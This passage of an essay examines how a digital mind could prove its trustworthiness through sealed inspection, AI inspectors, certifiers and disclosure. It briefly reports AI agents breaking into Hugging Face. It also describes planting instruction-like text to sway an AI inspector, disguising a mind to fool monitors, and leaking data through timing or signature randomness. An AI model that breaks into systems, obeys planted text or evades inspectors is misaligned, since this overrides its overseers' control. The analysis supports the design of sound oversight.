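3. Vera sends in an encrypted copy of her state. The machine checks it against the cryptographic commitment to the Vera who will do the work.
4. The program examines the copy. It may read her memories, apply probes, or run the copy and question it.
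5. The machine signs the answer and sends it out.
6. The machine erases the copy, the program's notes and the program's own state.

| Step | What Vera relies on | What the partner relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The program hides no second question | The question captures the intention |
| Loading | The machine runs this program and nobody can look inside | The machine runs this program |
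| Entry | Only this machine can decrypt her state | The state is that of the Vera who will act |
| Examination | The program does not fail honest minds | Vera cannot fool the program |
| Answer | The answer carries no other information | Nobody has forged the answer |
| Erasure | Nothing survives | Nothing |

Arms-control inspectors face the same two-sided problem. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston use "certification" for the owner's check that an inspection device leaks no secrets, and "authentication" for the inspector's check that it works as designed. The inspector needs authentication because the device usually stays with the owner, who could tamper with it.

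### Sealed hardware and its recent failures

A trusted execution environment is the obvious choice for this kind of inspection. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes how such a machine shows which program it is running, through *remote attestation*. The partner sends the machine a fresh random number. The machine computes a hash of its program and signs the hash and the number together, using a secret key protected by the hardware. The partner then checks the signature and the number, and compares the hash with that of the agreed program. An old statement would fail this check because it would contain a different number. But anyone who extracts the key can sign a false statement that the machine is running the agreed program.

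In October 2025, researchers extracted such keys, in some cases from fully updated machines. The Hacker News (2025) reported that their attack, TEE.fail, broke Intel's and AMD's protections, and that they could use the stolen keys to defeat the protections on Nvidia's graphics processors, which run AI models. The attack requires physical access to the machine, and Intel (2025) considers physical attacks of this type outside the scope of its protection. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is exactly the threat these products are supposed to withstand.

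Two more attacks followed in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes one that needs no physical access. It lets a dishonest host read protected memory on AMD servers and forge attestations, and AMD has issued firmware updates for the flaw. In September, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) showed that a device made from $159 of parts could be used to forge attestations on Intel machines. Someone has to install the device during a brief visit, which the paper suggests a rogue technician, a supplier or a government could arrange. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* adds that a simple software patch cannot fix the problem.

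A genuine attestation shows which software is running, but not necessarily which machine the client is connected to. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports that attackers could divert a connection to a compromised machine after the client had verified a legitimate one. Vera could therefore send her mind to a compromised machine even after checking the attestation.

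So it matters who holds the hardware. Vera's employer might forge a pass if it hosts the inspection, while the partner, as host, might read her mind. That would be harder to undo, because nobody can recall a stolen copy. A guarded site run by a neutral party would be safer than either, although both sides would have to trust the guards.

Using several machines makes a false report harder to forge but increases the risk that Vera's mind will leak. Suppose each machine has an independent 5 per cent chance of being compromised. If three machines from different makers must all report a pass, the chance that someone can forge all three reports is one in 8,000. But each machine holds Vera's whole mind, and the chance that at least one leaks it is about 14 per cent. She could split her encrypted state so that no machine holds all of it, but the inspector would then have to work on the pieces without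 joining them, which requires the slow cryptography the hardware was supposed to replace.

### Questions too vague for cryptography

The partner may care less about copying than about whether Vera will treat it fairly. No one has a formula for fairness, but people judge it all the time, and a capable AI model might too. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using such a model as the trusted third party. The two sides agree on the model, its written instructions, and the permitted inputs and outputs. In one of the paper's examples, a regulator wants to know whether a business stores customers' data unsafely. The model reads the company's code and may answer only "YES" or "NO".

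This kind of inspection requires a competent, trustworthy model that keeps nothing from one run to the next, and information must enter and leave only by agreed routes. In early 2025, researchers considered each condition only partly achievable. The guarantees are also weaker than those of cryptography, because a question in ordinary language may not supply the exact statement that a proof needs.

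Shumailov and colleagues tested how well Gemini-1.5-Flash, a model from 2024, could check three-colorings, the example used earlier to explain zero-knowledge proofs. On a thousand random graphs, it was right only 35 per cent of the time. It recognized 14 per cent of the correct colorings, though 83 per cent of the colorings it accepted were correct. These results may not apply to newer models. The model did better at writing a program to check the coloring than at checking it directly, and this finding is more likely to last. An inspector should therefore use ordinary software for exact tasks, such as searching Vera's records for copied files.

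Duddu and He built what they describe as the first working system of this kind, using models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Without defenses, the models leaked private inputs in up to 100 per cent of trials with hostile questions. Special training and a second model that checked and rewrote suspicious answers cut this to between 0 and 5 per cent. A query took seconds, whereas a cryptographic method that hides the input from the computer processing it takes about five minutes per token with a model of similar size.

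Those leakage figures count only the names, places, dates, email addresses and phone numbers that an automatic detector had marked as private beforehand. Vera's plan to leave her employer might contain none of them. An inspector that writes free text could therefore give her plan away without the second model noticing, which is a good reason to let the inspector answer only "pass" or "fail".

### An agent that examines a secret and forgets it

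Inventors have long had a version of Vera's problem. A buyer will not pay for an idea without hearing it, but has less reason to pay after hearing it. In *NDAI Agreements*, Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) propose that both sides send AI agents into a trusted execution environment. The buyer gives its agent a spending limit, and the inventor's agent shows the invention to the buyer's agent. If the agents agree on a price, the environment releases the invention and the payment together; otherwise, it deletes the whole session.

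Suppose an invention is worth 100 with the buyer's investment, and the inventor could make 40 from it by herself. Without protection she keeps it secret, so she gets 40 and the buyer gets nothing. Inside the environment, the agents split the extra 60 equally, which gives her 70 and the buyer 30. The arrangement works because the buyer's agent can forget on request, which no human buyer can do.

The same idea could sometimes make Vera's promise unnecessary. If a copy of her did the project inside the sealed environment and only the finished work came out, the Vera outside would never see the designs. The partner would still have to check that the designs were not hidden in the finished work.

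Stephenson and colleagues accept that such hardware is imperfect and calculate how valuable a secret it can protect. They divide the secret among machines from different providers, so that *k* providers must collude to steal it. If *k* is three and each breach has a 50 per cent chance of being noticed, theft is profitable only if the secret is worth more than 21 times the penalty each provider would face. If the chance is 10 per cent, the limit falls to about 1.1 times the penalty. (One line of their derivation requires every breach to be noticed; these figures use their final formula, which requires only one to be noticed.) A penalty high enough to protect a mind is hard to set, because a thief could put copies of the mind to work for years.

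An agent inside the environment may also be unable to confirm where it is. In *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026), the inventor's agent learns about the protections from its written instructions, and a dishonest host could write the same instructions for an unprotected machine. Vera should therefore check the attestation before any copy of her enters the environment.

### Checking a warhead without looking at it

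Nuclear inspectors want to confirm that an object is a real warhead, while its owner wants to hide the design. One solution, the *information barrier*, seals the inspection inside a device that measures the warhead, analyzes the data and shows only a green or a red light. But each side has to trust electronics that the other might have tampered with. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), by Glaser and colleagues, further develops a test designed never to record the secret.

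Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested the idea with detectors in which neutrons leave countable bubbles. Suppose the neutron beam would leave about 1,200 bubbles in an empty detector with nothing in the way, and about 500 with a genuine warhead in the way. The owner secretly puts about 700 bubbles in the detector beforehand, so a genuine warhead brings the total to about 1,200, the same as if the detector had started empty and there were no warhead. A fake that lets through enough neutrons for 600 bubbles brings the total to about 1,300.

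The random variation must not reveal the secret number either. Such a count typically varies by about its square root, which is 35 for 1,200. If the owner added exactly 700 bubbles each time, only the other 500 would vary, by about 22, and an inspector who saw enough results could work out the secret number from their spread. The owner therefore creates the first 700 with neutrons as well, so they vary in the same way.

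The inspector randomly assigns detectors to objects to stop the owner from preparing a special detector for each fake. Suppose there are ten objects, and only the reference warhead is genuine. The owner prepares one honest set of detectors and nine sets that match the fakes. There is a one in ten chance that the inspector assigns the honest set to the reference warhead, in which case everything passes. If the test also misses a mismatch 10 per cent of the time, the owner's chance of escaping detection is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. Two independent rounds would reduce that to under 4 per cent.

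The experiment used arrangements of aluminum and steel cubes in place of warheads. The matching arrangement gave a flat result with only the expected noise. Three of the four fakes stood out clearly. In the fourth, an aluminum cube replaced a steel one, and chance would produce a result like this about 1.3 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore suggested a stricter criterion or more tests. They used one beam energy, one viewing angle and no nuclear material.

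Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015), in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*, had already pointed out that such a test shows only that objects match. If the reference warhead were an empty container, other empty containers would pass. They thought the method was closer to template matching than to a cryptographic proof, but praised the inspector's last-minute choice.

This solves the easy half of Vera's problem, since comparing hashes is enough to show that two digital minds are identical. But her partner has no reference mind that it already knows to be honest, and an honest mind with a different history would not match one anyway. The last-minute choice is more useful to her partner because it also works against a mind that has prepared for its inspector.

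### What else an answer can carry

An answer limited to one bit can leak more than that through its timing. If the program may answer at any of 1,000 seconds, the choice of second can carry almost ten more bits. Duddu and He make their main model produce a fixed amount of text so that its running time does not depend on the content. But clean answers in their system took 10.5 to 11.8 seconds, while answers that needed rewriting took about 40. Unless the system makes every answer take the same time, anyone who times the answers can tell when the first draft contained something sensitive.

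Vera's machine should therefore answer at a fixed time and report "fail" if the program crashes, since silence would otherwise be a third possible answer. The signature needs similar care, because many signature schemes use a random number, and a dishonest program could hide information by choosing that number.

The one bit that the inspector is allowed to report could also reveal the wrong thing. A partner that supplied the inspector could train it to fail any mind that planned to change employers. Vera might find such a rule by reading an ordinary program, but she could not easily find it among billions of weights.

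### An inspector that the mind can sway

A cryptographic check applies the same equation whatever Vera's memories contain, but an AI inspector has to interpret them, and some may be there to influence it. Her employer could plant a false record of loyal service, or a passage that reads like an instruction to pass her. Shumailov and colleagues warn that if the model's weights are public, an attacker can develop misleading inputs in private. The employer could try thousands of versions of Vera on the inspector and submit one that passed.

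As with the test situations described earlier, the partner should choose the inspectors only after Vera has fixed her state. If her disguise would fool ten of twenty available models and the partner picks three at random, it will fool all three about 10.5 per cent of the time. The protection is weaker if the models had similar training, because a disguise that fools one may then fool nearly all of them.

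An honest Vera can also fail the inspection, and she will not know why. The inspector could explain its reasons to her alone without revealing anything to the partner, but a copier given the same explanation could use it to improve her disguise.

### Erasing the inspector

Judging what a mind like Vera intends may require a program that is also a mind. If the inspector runs a copy of Vera to question her, each inspection creates two minds and erases both. A company that inspected a thousand workers every morning would erase at least 365,000 inspectors a year.

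One defense of erasing the inspector is that it loses very little. If it agreed to the work, and a mental snapshot from just before the inspection continues afterwards, erasure may resemble losing the memory of an hour. This is less convincing for an inspector created for a single inspection, since no earlier version continues. Even with a snapshot, the inspector agreed before seeing anything. After an hour inside Vera's mind, it might want to keep what it learned, and the procedure gives it no way to withdraw its consent.

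The inspector might also discover that someone was torturing Vera, but if it can only report "pass" or "fail", it cannot call for help. The two sides could add "this mind needs protection" as a third answer, but Vera would then be disclosing a second fact about herself, and a dishonest inspector could use that answer as a signal. A simpler program with no experiences would avoid these problems, if it could still judge her and anyone could be sure it had no experiences.

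### Comparison with cryptographic proof

| | Cryptographic proof | Sealed inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Exact statements that a computer can check | Also questions that call for judgment |
| Cost | Many times the original computation | Roughly the cost of running the inspector |
| Trust needed for a correct answer | Mathematical assumptions, correct software and a good predicate | The hardware, its custodian and an inspector that Vera cannot fool |
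| Trust needed for privacy | The cryptography | The hardware, its custodian, the limits on output and the erasure |
| Worst failure | A false proof or the exposure of hidden data | A forged answer or the theft of the whole mind |

Of the two approaches, only sealed inspection could currently examine a mind as large as Vera's for something as loosely defined as good faith. Cryptographic proof is better when an exact predicate is enough and the proof is practical to compute, because no second machine has to hold her mind.

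The two can also be combined. The statement "this AI model, given Vera's memories and these instructions, answers 'pass'" is exact enough to prove, whereas "Vera will deal fairly" is too vague. At the speed and price that Solberg reported for a model with 32 billion parameters, proving the verdict of an inspector that had read a million tokens of her memories would take about six hours and cost about $16. These estimates leave out the extra work of keeping the memories hidden and assume that time and price grow only in proportion to the text. Vera could then run the inspector on her own machine, and the partner would no longer need to trust sealed hardware. The partner would still need to choose the model after Vera had fixed her state, because the proof would be just as valid if she had fooled the inspector.

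## Organizations that certify trustworthiness and keep the evidence sealed

Vera's partner may not own a sealed machine or know how to choose an inspecting program. It could rely on a certifier, an organization that inspects many minds, announces which ones it trusts and keeps the evidence sealed. But the certifier depends on fees and wants repeat business, and nobody outside it can check its verdicts against the evidence.

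### Why a certifier may prefer to reveal little

In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) studied certifiers that learn what sellers know about their goods and choose how much to tell buyers. In some markets, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether the goods meet a minimal standard, and it can still keep a large share of the gains from trade.

To illustrate with our own numbers, suppose digital minds are for hire, and their value to an employer ranges evenly from −50 to 100, where a negative value means the mind does more harm than good. Each mind knows its value but employers do not, so they pay every mind the average, 25. A certifier then offers to certify any mind worth at least 0, without disclosing its exact value. Certified minds are worth 50 on average, so competing employers pay 50 for them. They pay nothing for the rest, because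 they assume a mind without a certificate would have failed. A certificate is therefore worth 50 to every mind that can get one, and the certifier can charge almost that much. Employers no longer hire harmful minds, but the certifier takes nearly all of this benefit, and the useful minds lose the 25 they used to earn.

If the certifier published exact scores and still charged 50, only minds worth more than 50 would pay, and it would earn half as much. A rival could draw away the best minds by publishing exact scores for a fee of 10, since a mind worth 100 would keep 90 by switching. As the best minds left, a plain pass would be worth less, and the next best would have a reason to follow. Lizzeri shows that competition can lead certifiers to reveal quality fully. Competition might therefore lower the fee but require Vera to disclose more.

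Certification also affects the quality of the minds that builders produce. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) found that a certifier gives sellers a reason to improve their goods, though a weaker one than they would have if buyers could see the quality for themselves. If a certificate shows only that a mind passed, its builder gains nothing by making it more trustworthy than the pass requires.

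### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The certifier in Lizzeri's model discloses little but is truthful, whereas a real one might sell false passes. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) examines this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants that could pollute heavily had to file a yearly audit by an outside auditor, whom they chose and paid. The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams needed a new license every two years, and an auditor could lose its license for an inaccurate report. But plants paid less for an audit, on average, than it cost to take the measurements properly, which suggests that auditors were not taking all of them.

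The researchers worked with the state regulator for two years and enrolled 473 plants. They randomly chose half of the plants in each of two regions for a new system with four parts:

- Each plant had to use an auditor assigned to it at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee that covered the work and left a modest profit.
- A technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat some readings. Auditors knew that the chance of a repeat was 20 per cent.
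- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how accurate the repeat visits showed them to be.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Duflo and colleagues found that auditors put 7 per cent of plants over the particulate limit when the true figure was 59 per cent. The new system made false reports of compliance 80 per cent less likely. Auditors who worked under both systems at once also made fewer false reports under the new one, so the reform had changed how auditors behaved and not just replaced dishonest auditors with honest ones. Pollution from the plants in the new system fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, cut their emissions.

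Because the researchers introduced all four parts together, the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They also warn that the results may not hold in other industries. Still, a certifier that Vera chose and paid herself would have the same conflict of interest as the auditors under Gujarat's old system.

Random assignment and a common pool would be easy to copy, but repeat checks would be harder. In Gujarat, the agency could return to the same chimney a couple of weeks later, but Vera may change between inspections. A second inspector would need an encrypted snapshot of her mind from the day of the first inspection, which it could match against her cryptographic commitment.

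### Why most failed minds may be honest

Even an honest certifier makes mistakes. Suppose it inspects 10,000 minds, of which 2 per cent are untrustworthy, and it judges each kind correctly 95 per cent of the time.

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy** | 9,310 | 490 | 9,800 |
| **Untrustworthy** | 10 | 190 | 200 |
| **Total** | 9,320 | 680 | 10,000 |

Only about 0.1 per cent of the minds that pass are untrustworthy, so a pass is very reassuring. But of the 680 that fail, only 190, or about 28 per cent, are untrustworthy. Most of the failures are honest minds because there are so many more honest minds to misjudge.

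A fail would mean something quite different in another population. In Vera's original example, four in five minds were copiers. If the same inspector examined a hundred minds from that population, 76 copiers and one honest mind would fail, so about 99 per cent of fails would be correct. A certifier that publishes only its accuracy therefore doesn't give employers enough information to interpret a fail.

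An employer with plenty of applicants can choose between a mind with a 28 per cent chance of being untrustworthy and one with a 0.1 per cent chance, and it will choose the second. Every employer that consults the certifier can reason the same way, so a single mistake could shut an honest mind out of work with all of them. The mistake would also affect its copies, since they share the state that failed. None of them could point to the error, because nobody may see the evidence.

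### Appealing against sealed evidence

The simplest appeal is a second inspection. If the second inspector is equally accurate and makes independent mistakes, then of the 680 minds that failed, about 180 untrustworthy ones and 25 honest ones will fail again. A mind that has failed twice is untrustworthy with a probability of about 88 per cent. The appeals would clear about 465 honest minds but also certify nine or ten more untrustworthy ones, raising the share of untrustworthy minds among certified minds from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. That seems worthwhile unless betrayal is catastrophic. The second inspector should come from a different maker, because one with the same blind spots as the first would mostly repeat its mistakes.

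A second verdict still gives Vera no chance to answer the case against her. Courts face a similar problem with secret intelligence. In some national security cases in the United Kingdom, a lawyer with security clearance, called a *special advocate*, sees the secret evidence and argues for the person it concerns. The advocate then usually needs permission to discuss the case with that person. The advocate can attack weak reasoning but may miss an innocent explanation that only that person could supply. In *A and Others v United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that detained suspects must know enough about the allegations to give their advocates effective instructions.

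Unlike a human suspect, Vera could send a copy of herself into the sealed environment to hear the inspector's reasons and answer them. The copy would know, for example, if a memory of planning to steal designs came from a novel she was writing. It could not bring the inspector's reasons back out, because they would help copiers, so it would have to stay sealed or be erased. That raises the same worries about consent as erasing an inspector.

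The certifier could instead give Vera a summary, such as "the inspector found that you would copy the designs if the access log failed". She could then instruct a human or digital advocate without learning how the inspector reached its conclusion. All these appeals require the certifier to keep the inspecting program and Vera's encrypted state for a while, instead of erasing everything immediately.

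### Grades, expiry and liability

A pass-or-fail result is the least that a certifier can usefully report, but it doesn't distinguish a mind that narrowly failed from one that planned to steal everything. Finer grades would distinguish them but reveal more about both. *Coarse Grades* notes that certifiers with pass-or-fail labels typically keep the exact results confidential. For instance, the voluntary Energy Star label in the United States shows only that a product has met a standard for low energy use, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label shows how much energy the product uses.

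Withholding detail can leave the public better informed, because more sellers then apply. Suppose minds' values range evenly from 0 to 100 and an inspection costs 40. If exact scores are published, a mind worth 80 would keep 40 after paying for the inspection. Employers would pay an uninspected mind the same amount, since minds worth less than 80 are worth 40 on average, so only the top fifth would apply. If the certificate shows only that a mind scored at least 50, certified minds are worth 75 on average and the rest 25. That difference of 50 exceeds the cost of inspection, so the whole top half would apply. Employers would know less about the best minds but more about the others, and their average squared error in estimating a mind's value would fall by about half.

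A certificate should also expire, since it describes a state that will change. But more frequent inspections create more chances for error. If the errors are independent, an honest mind that renews every year for ten years has a 40 per cent chance of being wrongly failed at least once. A copier who can reapply every month has a 46 per cent chance of passing at least once in a year. The certifier must therefore either limit attempts or take earlier failures into account.

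Liability can discourage careless passes, but it may also make the certifier too strict. In the earlier case where betrayal left the partner with −20, a wrongful pass left the partner 21 worse off than holding back. If the certifier had to pay that 21 but nothing for a wrongful fail, its safest choice would be to fail any mind it doubted at all. If it also had to pay Vera the 2 she lost through a wrongful fail, it would do best to pass any mind that was more than 91 per cent likely to be honest, which is also the point at which the partner should share.

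Wrongful fails are rarely discovered. A copier who passes may be caught later, but an honest mind who fails never sees the designs, so she can't show that she wouldn't have copied them. She could claim compensation only if the certifier accepted a successful appeal as proof of its mistake.

### What outside evaluators of AI companies may publish

Outside evaluators of AI companies already review confidential evidence and publish their conclusions. They assess models and safety practices rather than an agent's promise, but the negotiations over what they may reveal are similar.

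In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluator Apollo Research, argues that tests of a finished model come too late. Its example is the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The evaluators are supposed to examine that material on the public's behalf.

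Outside evaluators' right to publish has grown quickly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it, though it redacted nothing. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms announced in October. Six METR employees now have office space at Anthropic and access to many internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public without revealing what was removed. Anthropic is developing three levels of access, and only evaluators at the lowest level need its approval to publish.

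The first results came out in November. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. They could disclose this and list important evidence they could not discuss. Readers therefore knew how much they were taking on trust, which they could not have learned from a bare "pass". METR also publicly disagreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that the catastrophic risks from the models in use in mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

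OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of Altman's promise. Under the terms he quotes for Apollo, which will publish two reports, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview.

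Inspectors also need enough time to use their access. According to Mother Jones, the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One researcher later said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. Inspecting a whole mind would involve far more material than these researchers had.

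None of this removes the conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment addressed, because the companies still choose their evaluators. Anthropic is also paying one of them, the consulting firm Accenture, directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges there is still no settled way to fund independent evaluation.

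## Disclosure unraveling: when silence counts as bad news

Vera could refuse to apply for any certificate. But in the earlier example of a certifier that revealed only a pass, employers paid nothing for a mind without a certificate because they assumed it would have failed. In this process, called *unraveling*, those with good news disclose it, others read silence as bad news, and nearly everyone ends up disclosing. It also appeared in the example of the two countries on the verge of war.

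### How silence comes to mean the worst

Suppose digital minds come in five equally common levels of trustworthiness, worth 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 to an employer. Competing employers pay each mind what they expect it to be worth, and any mind can prove its level for free. If none of them does, employers pay every mind the average, which is 30. The table shows the silent group as it loses one level at a time.

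| Levels still silent | Pay for a silent mind | Next level to prove itself | Its gain from proving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| 10, 20, 30, 40 | 25 | 40 | 15 |
| 10, 20, 30 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| 10, 20 | 15 | 20 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | None | 0 |

In the end, only the worst minds gain nothing from a proof, and employers can identify them even without one. Average pay is still 30, so the minds as a group have lost their privacy without earning more.

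*From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) traces the argument to 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. In these models the prover can be vague but can't lie. Vagueness doesn't help, because a skeptical employer treats a mind that proves only "I am worth at least 20" as worth exactly 20.

Unraveling can also be harmless. In Vera's original game, where one mind in five was honest, the partner refused everyone and each side got 1. If honest minds prove their intention, they and the partner each get 3. The copiers' silence then reveals what they are, but they still get 1 because the partner was already refusing them.

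The argument has four premises, each of which can be false: proof is free, verifiers know that everyone can prove, verifiers are skeptical of silence, and all provers want to look better.

### Minds that may have no proof

An honest mind may be unable to prove its honesty, for instance because known methods give bounds too loose for its network. Its silence then looks the same as a dishonest mind's. *Unraveling Privacy* (Peppet, 2011) gives the example of a seller who has never counted the oranges in her crate and can't prove that she doesn't know the number.

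Ronald Dye introduced this kind of uncertainty into disclosure theory in 1985. Suppose levels of trustworthiness range evenly from 0 to 1, and a share *p* of minds can prove theirs, whatever their level. Those that can will do so if their level is above some cutoff *t*. The silent group then contains the minds without proof, whose average level is ½, and the minds that are hiding a level below *t*, whose average is *t*/2. A mind exactly at the cutoff must do equally well either way, so the average level of the whole silent group must equal *t*:

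[(1 − *p*)/2 + *pt*²/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *pt*] = *t*

If half of all minds can prove their level, this reduces to *t*² + 2*t* = 1, and the cutoff is about 0.41.

| Minds that can prove | Cutoff | Minds that stay silent | Silent minds that could have proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

A few minds that can't prove their level therefore let many others hide theirs by staying silent, but the minds without proof are undervalued as a result. When nine minds in ten can prove their level, a mind at 0.9 that can't is treated as if it were at 0.24. Silence also gives less protection as the tools for proving spread.

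### What a proof costs

Costs also keep some minds silent. In the earlier example, where an inspection cost 40 and the score was published, only minds worth more than 80 out of 100 applied. When levels are evenly spread, the cutoff is twice the cost. On a scale from 0 to 1, a cost of 0.1 leaves the bottom fifth silent, and at a cost of 0.5 or more nobody gains by proving anything.

The drawback of disclosure need not be financial. If every mind dislikes exposure as much as losing 0.1 in pay, four in five will still disclose. Average pay across all minds stays at 0.5, so minds are 0.08 worse off on average than if proof had been impossible.

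This protection weakens as disclosure gets easier. Peppet cites a study of used-car auctions on eBay, where sellers disclosed what they could easily show in photographs and disclosed less when it was harder to do so. A proof of age from a digital driving license already takes a fraction of a second, while a proof about a whole mind would be slow and expensive, if it is possible at all. Privacy about credentials is therefore likely to unravel well before privacy about intentions.

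### Provers who do not all want to look better

Skepticism deters silence only if the verifier can assume something about a silent mind that no mind would want assumed. *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication* (Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet, 2014) studies when this is possible. Suppose an arrow runs from one kind of mind to another whenever the first would gain by passing for the second. If the arrows never form a cycle, every group contains a worst case, a kind that no other member of the group would gain by passing for. The verifier can then deter silence or vagueness by assuming the worst case.

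Silence has no worst-case interpretation when the types that minds want to pass for form a cycle. Suppose an employer gives each mind the work it does best, but natural drafters would rather check, natural checkers would rather negotiate, and natural negotiators would rather draft. If the employer gives silent minds drafting, the negotiators stay silent to get it. If it gives them checking, the drafters stay silent, and if it gives them negotiating, the checkers do. Hagenbach and Perez-Richet's laboratory study, *Communication with Evidence in the Lab*, found that receivers did better in games without cycles and senders did better in games with them.

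A prover may also gain nothing by proving everything. Suppose an employer values Vera's work at 100 and will make one final wage offer. As far as the employer knows, the lowest wage she would accept is equally likely to be any figure from 0 to 100, so its best offer is 50. If her minimum is 60 and she stays silent, she will turn down that offer and lose the job. If she proves the exact figure, the employer will offer 60 and she will gain nothing. But if she proves only that her minimum is at least 50, and the employer still regards every figure from 50 to 100 as equally likely, its best offer is 75, and she gains 15.

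Ali and colleagues prove that in a broad class of such settings, including pricing and insurance, almost any level of disclosure between complete silence and complete openness can result. Some of these outcomes leave the prover worse off than if disclosure had been impossible. The outcome therefore depends heavily on which interpretation of partial disclosure becomes customary.

How much provers reveal also depends on the verifier's options. In the five-level example, employers could adjust pay to any change in their estimate, but Vera's partner can only share or hold back. Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026), in *Withholding Verifiable Information*, show that with so few options, provers may be able to withhold a great deal. In the case where betrayal was very harmful, the partner needed to be about 91 per cent sure that a mind was honest before sharing. Suppose minds' chances of being honest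 are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, and every mind above about 83 per cent proves only that it is above that level. Their average is about 91 per cent, so the partner shares with all of them, and a mind at 99 per cent gains nothing by proving more.

This outcome isn't guaranteed. If the partner assumed each of these minds was barely above 83 per cent, it would refuse them, and the better ones would have to prove more. Shishkin and colleagues find that the same situation can support anything from full disclosure to extensive withholding.

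### How people and language models read silence

Real verifiers are often less skeptical than the theory assumes. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Many receivers trusted silence too much unless they got repeated feedback. The senders predicted the receivers' behavior accurately on average, and those who expected more trust withheld more.

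In the five-level example, suppose employers naively pay 22 for a silent mind. The minds worth 10 and 20 will stay silent, and employers will overpay them by 7 on average. An employer that hires one mind a year may never notice the overpayment, but one that hires thousands will have the feedback that most people lack.

Markets outside the laboratory also unravel only partway. Peppet describes a study of American salad dressings from before nutrition labels were compulsory. Low-fat dressings consistently carried labels, but those with more fat did not. Shoppers may have found it hard to assume the worst, because there was no obvious limit to how much fat an unlabeled bottle might contain. In another study, of colleges where submitting admission test scores was optional, women and African Americans were more likely to withhold even respectable scores. The study suggested that these groups might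 share an informal norm against a test they considered unfair. Such norms could also protect digital minds, but Peppet expects them to be weak where disclosure brings large benefits.

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) tested five language models as senders and receivers in simulated recruitment, insurance claims and used-car sales. The sender chose which facts to state, and the receiver could pay to check some of them. The paper measured how much senders omitted and how far receivers lowered their estimates of whatever was missing. Models that were good senders were often poor receivers, and senders shifted between inventing, exaggerating and omitting facts as checking became easier or harder.

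Skepticism can also go wrong when facts are related. Mahmud and colleagues describe an insurance agent that notices a patient's claim leaves out risk factors. The agent treats the omission as suspicious, but wrongly associates it with a severe illness and judges the claim too favorably. The researchers improved receivers without retraining them by giving them written advice drawn from the best performances in earlier rounds. If adding such advice is this easy, people's reluctance to treat silence as bad news may not protect Vera for long once machines do the hiring.

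### Losing privacy without coercion

Privacy law usually tries to give people control over their information. Peppet argues that this control can undo their privacy, because people who can disclose a fact may come under pressure to do so. He begins with a driver who lets his insurer monitor his car in return for a discount of up to 25 per cent. Once most careful drivers accept, the insurer can charge the others more without knowing how they drive, even though no one has forced them to accept a monitor or stolen their data.

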